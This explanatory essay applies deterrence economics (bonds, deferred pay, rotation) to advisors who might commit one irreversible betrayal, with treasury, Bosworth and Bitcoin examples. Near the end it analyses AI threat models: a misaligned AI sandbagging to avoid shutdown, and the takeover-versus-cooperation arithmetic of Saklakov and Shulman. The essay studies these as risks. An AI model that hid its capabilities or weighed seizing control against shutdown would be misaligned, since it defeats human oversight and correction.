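# Why bonds, rotation and reputation fail against a single catastrophic betrayal by an advisor

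## How bonds, rotation and reputation deter an advisor

A principal is a person or body that takes advice and bears its consequences, such as an investor, a patient or a finance ministry. An advisor is the person, firm or AI system whose advice or delegated decisions the principal relies on. The advisor usually knows more than the principal, so the principal cannot check everything. This leaves room for betrayal, in which the advisor serves its own ends against the principal. Game theorists call this defection. Principals commonly guard against it by asking for a bond that the advisor can lose, by rotating advisors, or by offering the prospect of future business. These safeguards deter betrayal when the advisor would lose at least as much from it, on average, as it would gain. Most betrayals are small enough to meet that condition, but a few are far too large, and some of those would also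 remove the people who would have punished the advisor.

### Why principals delegate

The leader of an organisation cannot make every decision, so chief executives delegate to middle managers and politicians to policy advisors. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) starts from that observation and from Bengt Holmström's 1977 model, in which the advisor has better information than the principal but also a bias, such as a steady preference for larger budgets. To use the information, the principal has to give the advisor discretion, and the advisor can then steer the decision toward its own preferences.

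Under standard assumptions, the principal does best to let the advisor choose freely up to a cap. Suppose the right budget for a department is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million, the advisor always wants 10 million more than is right, and losses grow with the square of the error. The best cap is then 90 million, because the advisor wants 90 million or more only when the right figure is between 80 and 100 million, and those figures average 90 million. A stronger bias calls for a lower cap. Removing discretion altogether also has a drawback, since Ball and Gao point out that an advisor with little control over the decision has little reason to gather information.

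This model has no penalties. The principal puts up with the advisor's bias because the information is worth more, as people often do. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the examples of a client who would rather not pay a financial advisor's fees and a patient who would like more of a doctor's time. They also prove that a principal willing to hand over any decision needs an advisor with almost perfectly matching values, but one who hands over only particular kinds of decision can do well with an advisor whose values differ a good deal, provided the advisor is competent enough.

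Advisors normally have somewhat different aims from those they advise, and a fair amount of discretion. Bonds, rotation and reputation are meant to stop them from going beyond tolerable bias to betrayal.

### The three safeguards

A bond is money or another asset that the advisor forfeits if the principal catches it in a betrayal. The simplest form is a deposit with a third party. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) found in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that explicit deposits are rare in ordinary employment. Employers often have to rely on the prospect of future pay to deter betrayal instead.

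Reputation usually means the prospect of future business. An advisor who expects years of fees has something to lose even without a deposit, and the client's unspoken threat to go elsewhere deters cheating in many contracts. In the best-known version for employees, from Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the employer pays a high wage so that losing the job hurts. Rasmusen (1992) adds that a well-paid worker wants extra money less and so is less tempted to cheat.

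Rotation means replacing the advisor at fixed intervals, whatever its record. Each successor goes through the predecessor's files, so a fraud that needs years of concealment is harder to hide. Rotation also limits the time any one advisor has to gain a private hold over the principal's affairs. But it weakens the threat of dismissal, because an advisor who must leave in three years has only three years of fees to lose.

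### The deterrence condition

One inequality covers the ordinary case:

q(B + V) ≥ G

- G, the gain, is what the advisor gets from the betrayal, net of anything it gives up even if the betrayal succeeds.
- B is the bond.
- V, the future value, is the present value to the advisor of keeping the principal's trust and continuing to draw its pay.
- q, the chance of punishment, is the probability that someone detects the betrayal and imposes the penalty, given that someone able to impose it remains.

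An honest advisor keeps its bond and its future income, worth B + V. A dishonest one gains G and keeps B + V only with probability 1 − q. Honesty is at least as good when B + V ≥ G + (1 − q)(B + V). Subtracting the last term from both sides gives the condition above, q(B + V) ≥ G, where the left side is the expected penalty and the right side is the gain. Rotation has no symbol of its own, but it probably raises q and certainly shortens the stream of future income counted in V.

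The reasoning comes from the economics of punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace it to Montesquieu, Beccaria and above all Bentham in the eighteenth century. Economists then left the subject almost alone until the Chicago economist Gary Becker took it up in 1968. In that article, which a later collection reprinted, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

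EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction, and U the offender's utility function. For someone indifferent to risk, utility is simply money and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. If the alternative is worth nothing extra, the offence stops paying once pf reaches Y. With q for p, B + V for f and G for Y, this is the deterrence condition. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the arithmetic at its plainest: a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters, to a first approximation, like a certain loss of $100.

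Dickens and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for employment. In their model a worker posts a bond b, earns a wage w, could earn r elsewhere, and gains 1 by shirking. The employer catches a shirker with probability p. The worker stays honest when p(b + w − r) ≥ 1. Only the part of the pay that the worker could not get elsewhere counts as a loss, so an advisor who could find an equally good post next week has a V close to zero, however high the fee.

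All of this assumes an advisor who weighs gains against losses. Becker did not think this required perfect knowledge or rapid calculation, and it seems a fair approximation for a commercial advisor. But an advisor with scruples may stay honest even where the condition fails, and one who is devoted to a cause or badly underestimates q may betray even where it holds. Becker also showed that people who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its size, while people who dislike risk respond more to the rise in size. Herrmann and colleagues, who also model agents as maximising expected utility, concede that real agents rarely do so. They single out AI systems built on neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with the context. A principal can use the condition as a benchmark for such a system but would be unwise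 to treat it as a prediction.

### A treasury advisor

Take an advisor to a national treasury who recommends where to place the reserves and which large payments to approve. The advisor earns 2 million a year, in whatever currency. If the work would otherwise go on indefinitely, and the advisor has nothing comparable to fall back on, a discount rate of 5% makes the future value 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 million. The bond is 10 million and the chance of punishment is 0.9, which is generous. The expected penalty comes to

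0.9 × (10 + 40) = 45 million.

A fraud worth 20 million, such as steering a contract to a company the advisor secretly owns, does not pay, and q, the chance of punishment, could fall to 0.4 before it broke even. A betrayal worth 1 billion brings in more than twenty times the expected loss. Better auditing cannot deter it, because even if punishment were certain (q = 1), the advisor would lose only 50 million.

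In this calculation, the advisor keeps the proceeds even if the treasury catches it. If the treasury instead always recovers the full amount from an advisor it catches, the advisor keeps G only one time in ten, and the condition loosens to q(B + V) ≥ (1 − q)G. The largest betrayal that the treasury can deter rises from 45 million to 450 million. This increase shows how much ordinary deterrence depends on recovering what was taken, but the 1 billion betrayal is still profitable.

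These figures reflect a ceiling on the penalty. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, and where the harm is greater than that wealth, even the best available fine deters too little. The ceiling has a second effect, which Stigler described for criminal law. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, the thief may as well take five thousand. Penalties therefore have to keep rising with the size of the offence. The treasury can grade its penalties for small frauds by keeping only part of the bond, but it can take no more than 50 million. An advisor who has already decided to steal 60 million faces no further penalty for stealing 1 billion.

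### Decisive betrayal

The 1 billion betrayal violates the condition because of its size alone, even though courts and police are still in place. A worse case is a decisive betrayal, which is a single betrayal that nobody can undo and that, if it succeeds, leaves nobody able to punish the advisor.

To put an advisor beyond punishment, a betrayal must be irreversible and must also disable the institutions that would punish it. An archivist who burns the only copy of a document has done something irreversible, but the police can still make an arrest the next morning. A general who seizes the capital and loses it within a week has stopped the courts from working, but only for that week. Now suppose the treasury advisor's 1 billion transfer empties the reserves, the government falls as a result, and the new government owes its position to the advisor. The money is gone, and no one remains who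 could seize the bond or would want to.

Repeated small violations are likely to be detected. If each has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, the chance of at least one detection in twenty attempts is 88% by Stigler's formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A decisive betrayal happens only once, so there are no later attempts to detect, and it leaves nobody who could detect them.

Stigler inferred that ordinary criminals have a strong incentive to make very infrequent attempts at very large sums. Two things hold them back, he noted: large targets are better defended (Fort Knox is harder to enter than a liquor store), and the authorities pursue large offences harder. Defences are weaker against an advisor, because the principal has often already let it inside them. Pursuit is possible only if the authorities survive the betrayal. The definition of q assumes that they do, so the condition for decisive betrayals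 must also include the probability that the betrayal succeeds.

### AI systems as advisors

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisors, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad, and present recommendations drawn from an approved set of sources. They also follow up decisions with ministers around the clock. The stated aim is faster and more accurate decisions (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

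At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, within what the Dubai Media Office calls a governed framework. Ministers still formally decide, but the AI advisors' real authority, or effective control over decisions, depends on how often ministers follow recommendations without checking them. Company boards are in a similar position. The UAE had earlier announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would advise the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026, as Egypt Innovate reported in *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

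Other AI systems act as well as advise. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, after limiting them to a $100 plan. A minister can reject a bad recommendation, but a user whose assistant has already sent the email or paid the bill can only try to undo the action.

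B and V are hard to specify for systems like these, because a program has no salary to lose and no savings to deposit. The company that sells it has revenue and assets at stake, which a principal can estimate in the usual way. But penalizing the company deters the system only as far as the company can control what the system does.

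## Estimating what one decisive betrayal is worth to the advisor

A principal can read an advisor's bond and fees off the contract. No document records what the advisor would gain from a betrayal, so the principal has to estimate it from the decisions the advisor makes or influences. For a decisive betrayal, the principal also needs s, the probability that the betrayal succeeds.

### Listing the decisions

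A practical way to start is to take the advisor's decisions one at a time and suppose that the advisor gives the worst possible recommendation and everyone follows it. Decisions that somebody else formally signs belong on the list too, if that person tends to sign without checking. For each entry the principal writes down what the advisor would get, what the principal would lose, and whether anyone could still punish the advisor afterwards. For the treasury advisor, three entries might look like this, with invented figures in millions:

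| Decision | Advisor's gain | Treasury's loss | Could anyone still punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award a contract to the advisor's own company | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Tip off a currency trader about a planned devaluation | 40 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Transfer the reserves to accomplices who then take power | 1,000 | 1,000 and the government | Only if it fails |

The advisor's stake of 50 million, with its expected penalty of 45 million, deters the crooked contract and, barely, the tip-off.

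The tip-off would earn the advisor 40 million and cost the treasury 2 billion, but the penalty only has to exceed the advisor's gain. A treasury that set the penalty by its own loss would demand a stake of more than 2 billion, which no advisor could post, even though 45 million is enough. The size of the loss matters when the treasury decides how carefully to check its estimates. If the trader would really pay 48 million, a stake of 45 million no longer deters the tip-off, and an underestimate of 8 million costs the treasury 2 billion.

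To estimate G for the transfer, the treasury should subtract the accomplices' shares and any fees the advisor would give up under the new government, then add whatever the advisor values besides money. An advisor who secretly works for a hostile state may value the treasury's loss for its own sake, in which case the gain can equal or exceed the loss.

### The condition for decisive betrayals

In the third entry the penalty threatens the advisor only if the attempt fails. With probability s it succeeds, the advisor gains G, and nobody is left to punish it. With probability 1 − s it fails and brings in nothing, and the authorities then detect and punish it with probability q, taking B + V. The advisor stays honest only if

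(1 − s)q(B + V) ≥ sG

or, rearranged,

B + V ≥ [s ÷ (1 − s)] × G ÷ q.

The term in square brackets is the odds of success, which grow without limit as s approaches certainty. With G at 1,000 million and q at 0.9, the advisor must have this much at stake:

| Chance of success (s) | B + V required (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 123 |
| 50% | 1,111 |
| 90% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 110,000 |

At even odds, the advisor would already have to put up more than it could steal. Solving for s gives the point at which a given stake stops working:

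s = q(B + V) ÷ [q(B + V) + G] = 45 ÷ 1,045, or about 4.3%.

The treasury's 50 million deters the transfer only if the transfer's chance of success is below about 4.3%. Perfect detection of failed attempts would raise that threshold only to 4.8%, while doubling the stake would raise it to 8.3%.

Much depends on the assumption that success removes every punisher. Suppose instead that after a successful betrayal there is still a probability k that someone able to punish survives. The condition becomes

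(1 − s + sk)q(B + V) ≥ sG.

When s and k are both 1, this reduces to the ordinary deterrence condition. At s = 99%, a k of 10% cuts the required stake from 110,000 million to about 10,000 million. That is still far beyond any advisor's means, but this reduction is the reason for having an outsider hold the bond.

### Estimating the chance of success

The treasury could estimate s by listing what has to go right for the advisor. A second official must sign the transfer (say a 20% chance), the receiving bank must release the money (30%), and the government must fall before it can recover the money (50%). Multiplying these gives 3%, which is under the threshold.

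That multiplication treats the obstacles as independent, but they rarely are. If the bank releases money whenever it sees two valid signatures, an advisor who has fooled the second official has mostly fooled the bank as well. If the bank's figure rises to 90%, s becomes 9% and the required stake is 110 million.

Averaging s over the year is another error, because the advisor can choose when to act and knows things about the timing that the treasury does not. If s is 3% in fifty weeks of the year and 20% in the two weeks when a deputy signs alone, the average is under 4%. But the treasury has to deter the advisor in those two weeks, when 50 million is far too little.

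With both estimates, the treasury can identify its worst entry, which may not be the one with the largest gain. Suppose the advisor could help a friendly faction into office for a reward of 200 million, with a 40% chance of success. Deterring that takes a stake of 148 million, while deterring the billion-unit transfer, which has a 9% chance of success, takes only 110 million.

Deterrence depends on the advisor's own estimate of s, even if that estimate is wrong. An overconfident advisor may attempt a hopeless betrayal, while a timid one may pass up a betrayal that is nearly certain to succeed. The principal can only guess at the advisor's estimate, and it seems safer to assume that an expert advisor knows the odds better than the principal does.

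### Why competence raises the stakes

Rulers have long had this problem with their chief ministers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) models it. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes this as the first model of the tradeoff between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

In one model, a ruler hires a vizier and promises a reward for loyalty. An enemy of the ruler, who may be strong or weak, then tries to win the vizier over. If the vizier joins a weak enemy, the plot fails and the ruler punishes the vizier. If the vizier joins a strong one, the ruler falls, and the promised rewards and threatened punishments lapse because they depended on the ruler's survival. The vizier therefore wants to know whether the enemy is strong or weak, and a competent vizier is better at judging this.

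In an invented example, half of all enemies are strong, and one vizier judges them correctly 60% of the time while another is right 95% of the time. When each concludes that an enemy is strong, the first has a 60% chance of joining a winning plot and the second a 95% chance. With the treasury's gain of 1,000 million and q of 0.9, the ruler would need a hold of about 1,700 million over the first vizier and 21,000 million over the second. Egorov and Sonin concluded that rulers, especially weak ones, give up competence to get loyalty.

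In a model by Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, summarised in the programme for the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026) session, the danger is instead that the agent will seize power and become the ruler. The new ruler then faces the same choice about whom to recruit. Competence in this model raises the gain from betrayal as well as the chance of success, because an agent who is good at preventing coups can expect to hold on to power after taking it.

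Gehlbach illustrates the results with three rulers:

- Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule. In the model, a ruler too inept to count on winning a contest for power does best alone, because keeping an agent loyal would cost more than the agent's help is worth. Large spoils of office have the same effect, since they give any agent more to seize.
- Stalin relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was capable but no Trotsky. Most rulers who recruit anyone pick from this middle range.
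- Kemal Atatürk worked comfortably for years with the gifted İsmet İnönü. He could afford to because he was himself so capable, which kept down an agent's chance of overthrowing him.

An earlier version of the work, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025), points out that a dictator may treat resignation as a betrayal and punish it with prison or death. A coup may then be the agent's only alternative to staying. A principal who punishes departure harshly can thus push a merely unhappy advisor toward the decisive betrayal.

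Buying loyalty with a share of power can also make betrayal easier. In a paper at the same American Economic Association session, Jack Paine shows that a share of power helps an opposition group defend what the ruler has promised it, but also makes the group more able to attack, so a ruler may prefer to risk a revolt rather than share power. For a treasury, the equivalent would be rewarding a trusted advisor with wider signing powers, which raises both V and s.

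Choosing a mediocre advisor is risky too. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an autocracy in which repression reduces the threat to the ruler but leaves the ruler with more to lose. They argue that as the stakes rise, the ruler cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and eventually makes a disastrous decision that better-informed subordinates cannot stop. Their examples are Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation.

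A principal who prefers mediocre advisors must also be able to recognise them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) sets out a model in which people would shut down any AI system they knew to be highly capable, because it might be misaligned (have goals that conflict with theirs). A capable system can hide its ability at some loss to itself, and testing sometimes fails to expose this. A misaligned system gains from hiding whenever the value of continued operation, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, exceeds that loss. People who see a weak performance then cannot tell a weak system from a capable one hiding its ability, and they do best to keep it running as long as capable systems are rare enough. Under these assumptions, a rule of employing only weak advisors would mostly select for advisors that look weak.

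### A hostage at Bosworth

Richard III of England tried to keep a powerful subordinate loyal with about the most valuable bond available, the man's eldest son. The subordinate was Thomas, Lord Stanley, the steward of Richard's household, who was married to Henry Tudor's mother. Henry landed in Wales in August 1485 to claim the throne. Dickinson and Curry's *Bosworth Primary Source Transcripts/Translations* reproduces the Crowland Chronicle's account, which an unknown but well-informed author finished within a year of the Battle of Bosworth. According to the chronicle, Richard let Stanley visit his Lancashire estates only if he sent his eldest son, George, Lord Strange, to the king. When Richard then summoned Stanley himself, Stanley pleaded sickness. Richard's men caught Strange preparing to escape, and he confessed to conspiring with his uncle, Sir William Stanley, and with Sir John Savage.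 Strange begged for mercy and promised that his father would come to the king's aid.

English Heritage (1995) puts Henry's army at 5,000 men, Richard's at 10,000 to 15,000, and the Stanleys' at 5,000 to 8,000, enough to change the result. Polydore Vergil, writing two decades or more later in *Excerpts from Anglia Historia*, places Thomas Stanley midway between the two armies on the morning of 22 August. Henry asked Stanley to join him, and Stanley replied that Henry should see to his own men first. Then Richard spotted Henry with only a small guard and charged. He killed the standard-bearer and had almost reached Henry when William Stanley arrived with 3,000 men. Richard's remaining troops fled, and he died fighting.

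Strange survived. According to the Crowland chronicle, Richard ordered him beheaded at once as the armies closed, but the men given the order decided that the battle mattered more than one prisoner and let him go. In a later ballad, which the Richard III Society American Branch (2021) retells, Richard's men persuade him to delay the execution until after the battle. The new king made Thomas Stanley earl of Derby and, according to the Latin text of Vergil that Dickinson and Curry print, appointed both Strange and William Stanley to his council.

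It is uncertain how much of this is true. Murrey and Blue's *A Strange Story* (2015) cites a deed that places Strange in Lancashire with his father on 18 July 1485. This is compatible with the Crowland chronicle, in which Strange joins the king only shortly before the landing on 1 August. More seriously, the paper raises the possibility that no source for the hostage story is independent of Crowland. Curry and Dickinson, in *Report on Military History for the Bosworth Battlefield Investigation*, add that Crowland covers the Stanleys' part before the battle but not during it, and historians still disagree about whether Thomas fought. Vergil has him crown Henry on the field, while a London chronicle gives that role to William.

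If the story is roughly right, the bond had several defects. It bound the wrong man, because William made the decisive attack and the hostage was only his nephew. Richard had also already denounced William as a traitor, so William had little to hope for from a royal victory. He waited to attack until the king had exposed himself, when the chance of success was high. The guards' refusal shows how q can collapse at the critical moment, when the people who must carry out a punishment have more urgent things to do or can see that power may be about to change hands.

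The Stanleys gained an earldom and high office, while Richard lost his kingdom and his life. Ten years later William Stanley tried again, this time backing the pretender Perkin Warbeck against Henry VII. According to Curry and Dickinson, the attempt failed and Henry, still king, had him executed.

### When poor odds make penalties work

Most people who contemplate overthrowing their principal are closer to William Stanley's position in 1495 than to his position in 1485. If the treasury advisor has a 1% chance of success, a stake of 11 million is enough to deter a billion-unit theft, and the advisor has 50 million at risk. Even a very large G does not make betrayal attractive when it will almost certainly fail and someone will be there to punish it.

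Carl Shulman makes a similar argument about AI in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, which could bring them into conflict with people. Shulman considers systems that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. Such a system would compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from attacking, given that it might lose. Its motive to attack is therefore weaker when success is less likely.

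Shulman's point changes the results of some later models considerably. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI system that earns a reward of 1 at every time step until people shut it down. It discounts the future by 1% a step, and the chance of shutdown is also 1% a step. Cooperating forever is then worth

1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

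Seizing control ends the risk of shutdown and is worth 99, minus whatever the system loses in the takeover. The system therefore gains by taking over as long as that loss is below about 49. Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted system would confront people by default, unless strong alignment or institutions prevented it.

Saklakov assumes, however, that every takeover succeeds. If failure instead means certain shutdown, and attacking has no other downside, then attacking is worth 99s, which exceeds the 50 from cooperating only if s is above about 51%. This threshold is much higher than the treasury's 4.3% because the system already has about half of what it could win. If people shut systems down at a rate of 10% a step, cooperation is worth only about 9 and the threshold drops to about 9%. Frequent shutdowns may be justified for other reasons, but in this model they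 leave the system with less to lose.

Shulman suggests two ways to make cooperation more attractive where nobody can build a reliably safe system. Developers could build systems that need few resources to be satisfied, and people could commit credibly to narrowing the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. In the treasury example, if the advisor had no use for anything beyond the first 200 million, G would fall to 200 million and the 50 million stake would deter betrayal if its chance of success were below about 18%. Few human embezzlers would be satisfied so easily, and a principal would need good evidence before relying on this in an AI system.

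The treasury can therefore rely on penalties only where it has good reason to think the chance of success, s, is below the threshold for that betrayal, which is about 4.3% for the transfer. It must reassess this whenever the advisor gains new access or becomes more capable, since either can push s past the threshold without any change in the contract. If a bank that now trusts two signatures starts making its own checks, and s falls from 9% to 3%, an attempt becomes a third as likely to succeed, and the advisor also no longer has a reason to make one.

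## Sizing a bond

The treasury advisor has 50 million at stake, made up of a 10 million bond and 40 million in future fees. A treasury that wants to deter larger betrayals can't realistically multiply the fees by twenty. A larger bond looks much cheaper, because an honest advisor eventually gets it back.

### Becker and Stigler's scheme

Becker and Stigler designed their bond for police officers, auditors and other officials whom offenders might bribe. It works in four steps:

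1. The official hands over the bond on taking the job.
2. Each year the official receives an ordinary salary plus the interest on the bond.
3. If the employer catches the official taking a bribe, it dismisses the official and keeps the bond.
4. If the official reaches retirement honestly, the employer returns the bond.

At 5% interest, a bond of 10 million pays the official 500,000 a year and returns the 10 million at retirement. Discounted at the same 5%, those payments are worth exactly 10 million on the first day, no matter when the official retires. An honest official therefore loses nothing by posting the bond, and the employer gets the protection without paying more than an ordinary salary.

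A wage above the market rate deters in the same way. The arithmetic appears in lecture slides by the economist Ben Olken (Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*). An official earns w, could earn v elsewhere, and receives the offer of a bribe b. With probability p the employer finds out and the official ends up with only v. Otherwise the official has both the wage and the bribe. Honesty and corruption are equally attractive when

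w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w), which simplifies to w − v = b(1 − p) ÷ p.

This is the deterrence condition for an official who loses the bribe when caught. An official who keeps the bribe even when caught must have b ÷ p at stake. For the treasury's 20 million crooked contract and a 0.9 chance of punishment, the first formula gives 2.2 million and the second 22 million. With a 0.1 chance, they give 180 million and 200 million, so recovering the proceeds does little to reduce the required stake when punishment is unlikely.

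Unlike a bond, a premium wage costs the employer money. Becker and Stigler therefore suggested selling the job for the value of the premium, which amounts to collecting a bond when the employee is hired.

### Deferred pay

An employer that cannot collect money up front can hold back pay instead. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) treats the withheld pay as a trust fund that the worker forfeits on dismissal. The worker stays honest once the fund is as large as the bond it replaces.

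But the fund starts at zero. Suppose a new treasury advisor posts no bond and could earn the same 2 million elsewhere, so V is also zero. The treasury holds back 1 million a year and credits it with 5% interest. Deterring the 20 million fraud takes a fund of 22 million, and the fraud remains profitable for the 16 years the advisor needs to build one.

Akerlof and Katz show that the employer often does best to close this gap by paying more than the market rate, with the extra due at retirement. They also mention a cheaper method: starting recruits in jobs that are easy to monitor and moving them to more responsible ones as their funds grow. For an advisor, that would mean no access to the reserves until it had a good deal to lose.

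Field evidence suggests that high pay works only in combination with monitoring. Olken's slides describe a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky of hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city began cracking down on corruption in 1996. The prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when auditing was most intense, and well-paid purchasing officers did no better than others. A difference appeared only in the next phase, after the auditors had eased off. Under very intense auditing, fear of detection was probably enough by itself to deter corruption. A study that ignored the changes in auditing would have found no effect of wages.

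### Why firms do the opposite

If a bond can be any size, a firm's cheapest policy is to demand an enormous bond and spend almost nothing on detection. Dickens and colleagues derive this from a simple model of the firm, then show that American firms did the reverse. Businesses spent about $12 billion a year on security in the 1980s. About 7% of private workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and Bank of America employed 20 people to monitor the 3,500 in its credit card division. Employees still stole between $15 billion and $56 billion a year. The economists considered possible reasons why firms do not demand large bonds instead.

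One possible reason bonds are rare is that workers do not have the money. Legal scholars call a person who cannot pay for the harm they do "judgment-proof", a problem that Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this explains ordinary employment, because firms could take whatever cash new workers have, and they rarely do. Wealth matters much more for a decisive betrayal. At even odds of success, the treasury advisor would need 1,111 million at stake, and borrowing the money would not help much, since a lender can recover only what the advisor owns.

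The holder may also be tempted to seize the bond. An employer that keeps forfeited bonds gains by accusing honest workers. Giving the money to charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, removes that direct gain, but the employer can still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepts lower pay. Dickens and colleagues ask whether readers would trust them with $10,000 that they could only give away. They note, however, that if fear of seizure were the main obstacle to bonds, large firms with good reputations would collect bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but they pay higher wages.

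Wrongful convictions also cost an honest advisor more as the bond grows. If the treasury held 1,111 million and wrongly convicted the advisor once in a hundred years, the advisor would lose an average of 11 million a year, more than five times its salary. Failing to punish the guilty lowers q and so raises the bond that the treasury needs, and q can be well below 1 even when inspection is certain. In an experiment in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects from 4% to 100%, but the share of spending that went missing fell only from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but the problems were mostly missing receipts and irregular tenders that would not have supported a prosecution.

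Dickens and colleagues mainly cite law and morale as obstacles to large bonds. English and American courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that exceeds the actual loss, and a bond large enough to make up for rare detection usually exceeds it. Honest workers also resent being asked for a large bond and may work less willingly. A national treasury could change the law for a single post and pay an advisor to put up with the insult, but it could not make the advisor rich enough to post a billion.

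### What the holder can be trusted to return

If an advisor is too poor to post a large enough bond, the principal can try promising a huge reward at the end of honest service instead. *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (Myerson, 2015) studies this approach for a prince whose provincial governors might embezzle or rebel. The prince minimizes costs by deferring the governors' rewards, but can defer only as much as they trust him to pay.

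If the treasury promised its advisor 1 billion on retirement, it would save 1 billion by finding a pretext to dismiss the advisor the week before. An advisor who foresees this will value the promise at much less than 1 billion, and the promise will deter betrayal only to the extent that the advisor believes it. Myerson's prince has a further reason to dismiss governors, because he can resell the vacant office. The governors therefore need an institution that monitors dismissals, and over time they can become an entrenched aristocracy with large claims on the ruler. A treasury that relied on deferred rewards would likewise end up owing a large sum to the advisor it was trying to control.

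### Paying for security by the hour

Bitcoin has no trusted party to hold a bond, so its costs show what a principal pays when nobody can seize one. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2025) condenses the problem into three equations.

Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks. Computer owners called miners add a block about every ten minutes, competing for a reward by doing otherwise useless calculations. The longest chain counts as the true record, so anyone with more computing power than all the honest miners combined can build a longer chain that leaves out their own recent payments, and then spend the same coins again.

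Let N be the amount of honest computing power, c the cost of running one unit of it for the time one block takes, and R the reward per block. Miners join until the reward only just covers their costs:

(1) N × c = R.

An attacker has to match the honest miners for long enough to rewrite the record. If that costs as much as m blocks of honest mining, the attack does not pay as long as

(2) m × N × c > G.

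Substituting the first equation into the second gives

(3) R > G ÷ m.

The left side is a payment that users make every ten minutes for as long as the system runs, while the right side is a fixed fraction of what an attacker could gain once. Budish (2023), an earlier draft of the same paper, estimates m at about 13 when sellers wait an hour before releasing goods, so the reward for each block must be at least 7.6% of G. Over a year, these rewards add up to about 4,000 times G. Protecting the system therefore costs $4 billion a year against a $1 million attack and $4 trillion a year against a $1 billion attack. If sellers waited a week, protection against the $1 billion attack would still cost about $48 billion a year.

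The same problem arises if only the current month's fee keeps an advisor honest. Each month's fee would have to exceed the most the advisor could steal that month. A bond is far cheaper because the same money deters betrayal year after year. Budish puts the cost of holding general-purpose collateral at under 1% of its value a year, provided that a court can seize it.

Bitcoin can escape equation (3) because miners now use chips that are useless for anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's own chips would become worthless, so they work like a bond. Budish calculates that this makes the system over 2,000 times more secure, enough to deter attacks worth up to roughly $10 billion. But this protection only works if an attack can make the system collapse. Someone who wants it to collapse, such as a speculator who has bet against the currency or a hostile government,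 then has a reason to attack that may outweigh the loss of the chips.

The cryptocurrency Ethereum tries to avoid this by confiscating an attacker's stake, which is money the attacker had to lock up in advance. According to Budish, one theorem shows that without outside help such a system cannot guarantee it will confiscate the stake before the attacker withdraws it. Long enough withdrawal delays make confiscation work, but only against an attacker who controls less than five-ninths of the total stake. Against a larger attacker, the system needs courts or some other outside authority. The treasury has the same problem when a betrayal would bring down the government that holds the bond.

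### A bond in outside hands

The natural reply is to lodge the bond with an outsider that would survive the betrayal, such as a bank in another country under the supervision of that country's courts. Let f be the chance that, after a successful betrayal, the outsider still has the bond, learns what happened and refuses to return it. The advisor then stays honest if

(1 − s)q(B + V) + sfB ≥ sG.

The second term is the expected penalty that the outsider adds for a successful betrayal. It does not include V because G already excludes any fees the advisor gives up by succeeding. When success is certain, the condition becomes B ≥ G ÷ f.

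With q and f both at 0.9, future fees of 40 million and a gain of 1 billion, the treasury would need a bond of this size:

| Chance of success (s) | Bond if the treasury holds it (millions) | Bond if an outsider holds it (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 70 | 64 |
| 50% | 1,071 | 536 |
| 99% | 109,960 | 1,100 |

Having an outsider hold the bond greatly reduces the amount needed to deter a betrayal that is almost sure to succeed, but the advisor would still have to post 1.1 billion. The actual bond of 10 million is too small even if it is held in Zurich. Moving it there raises the chance of success at which deterrence fails only from 4.31% to 4.34%.

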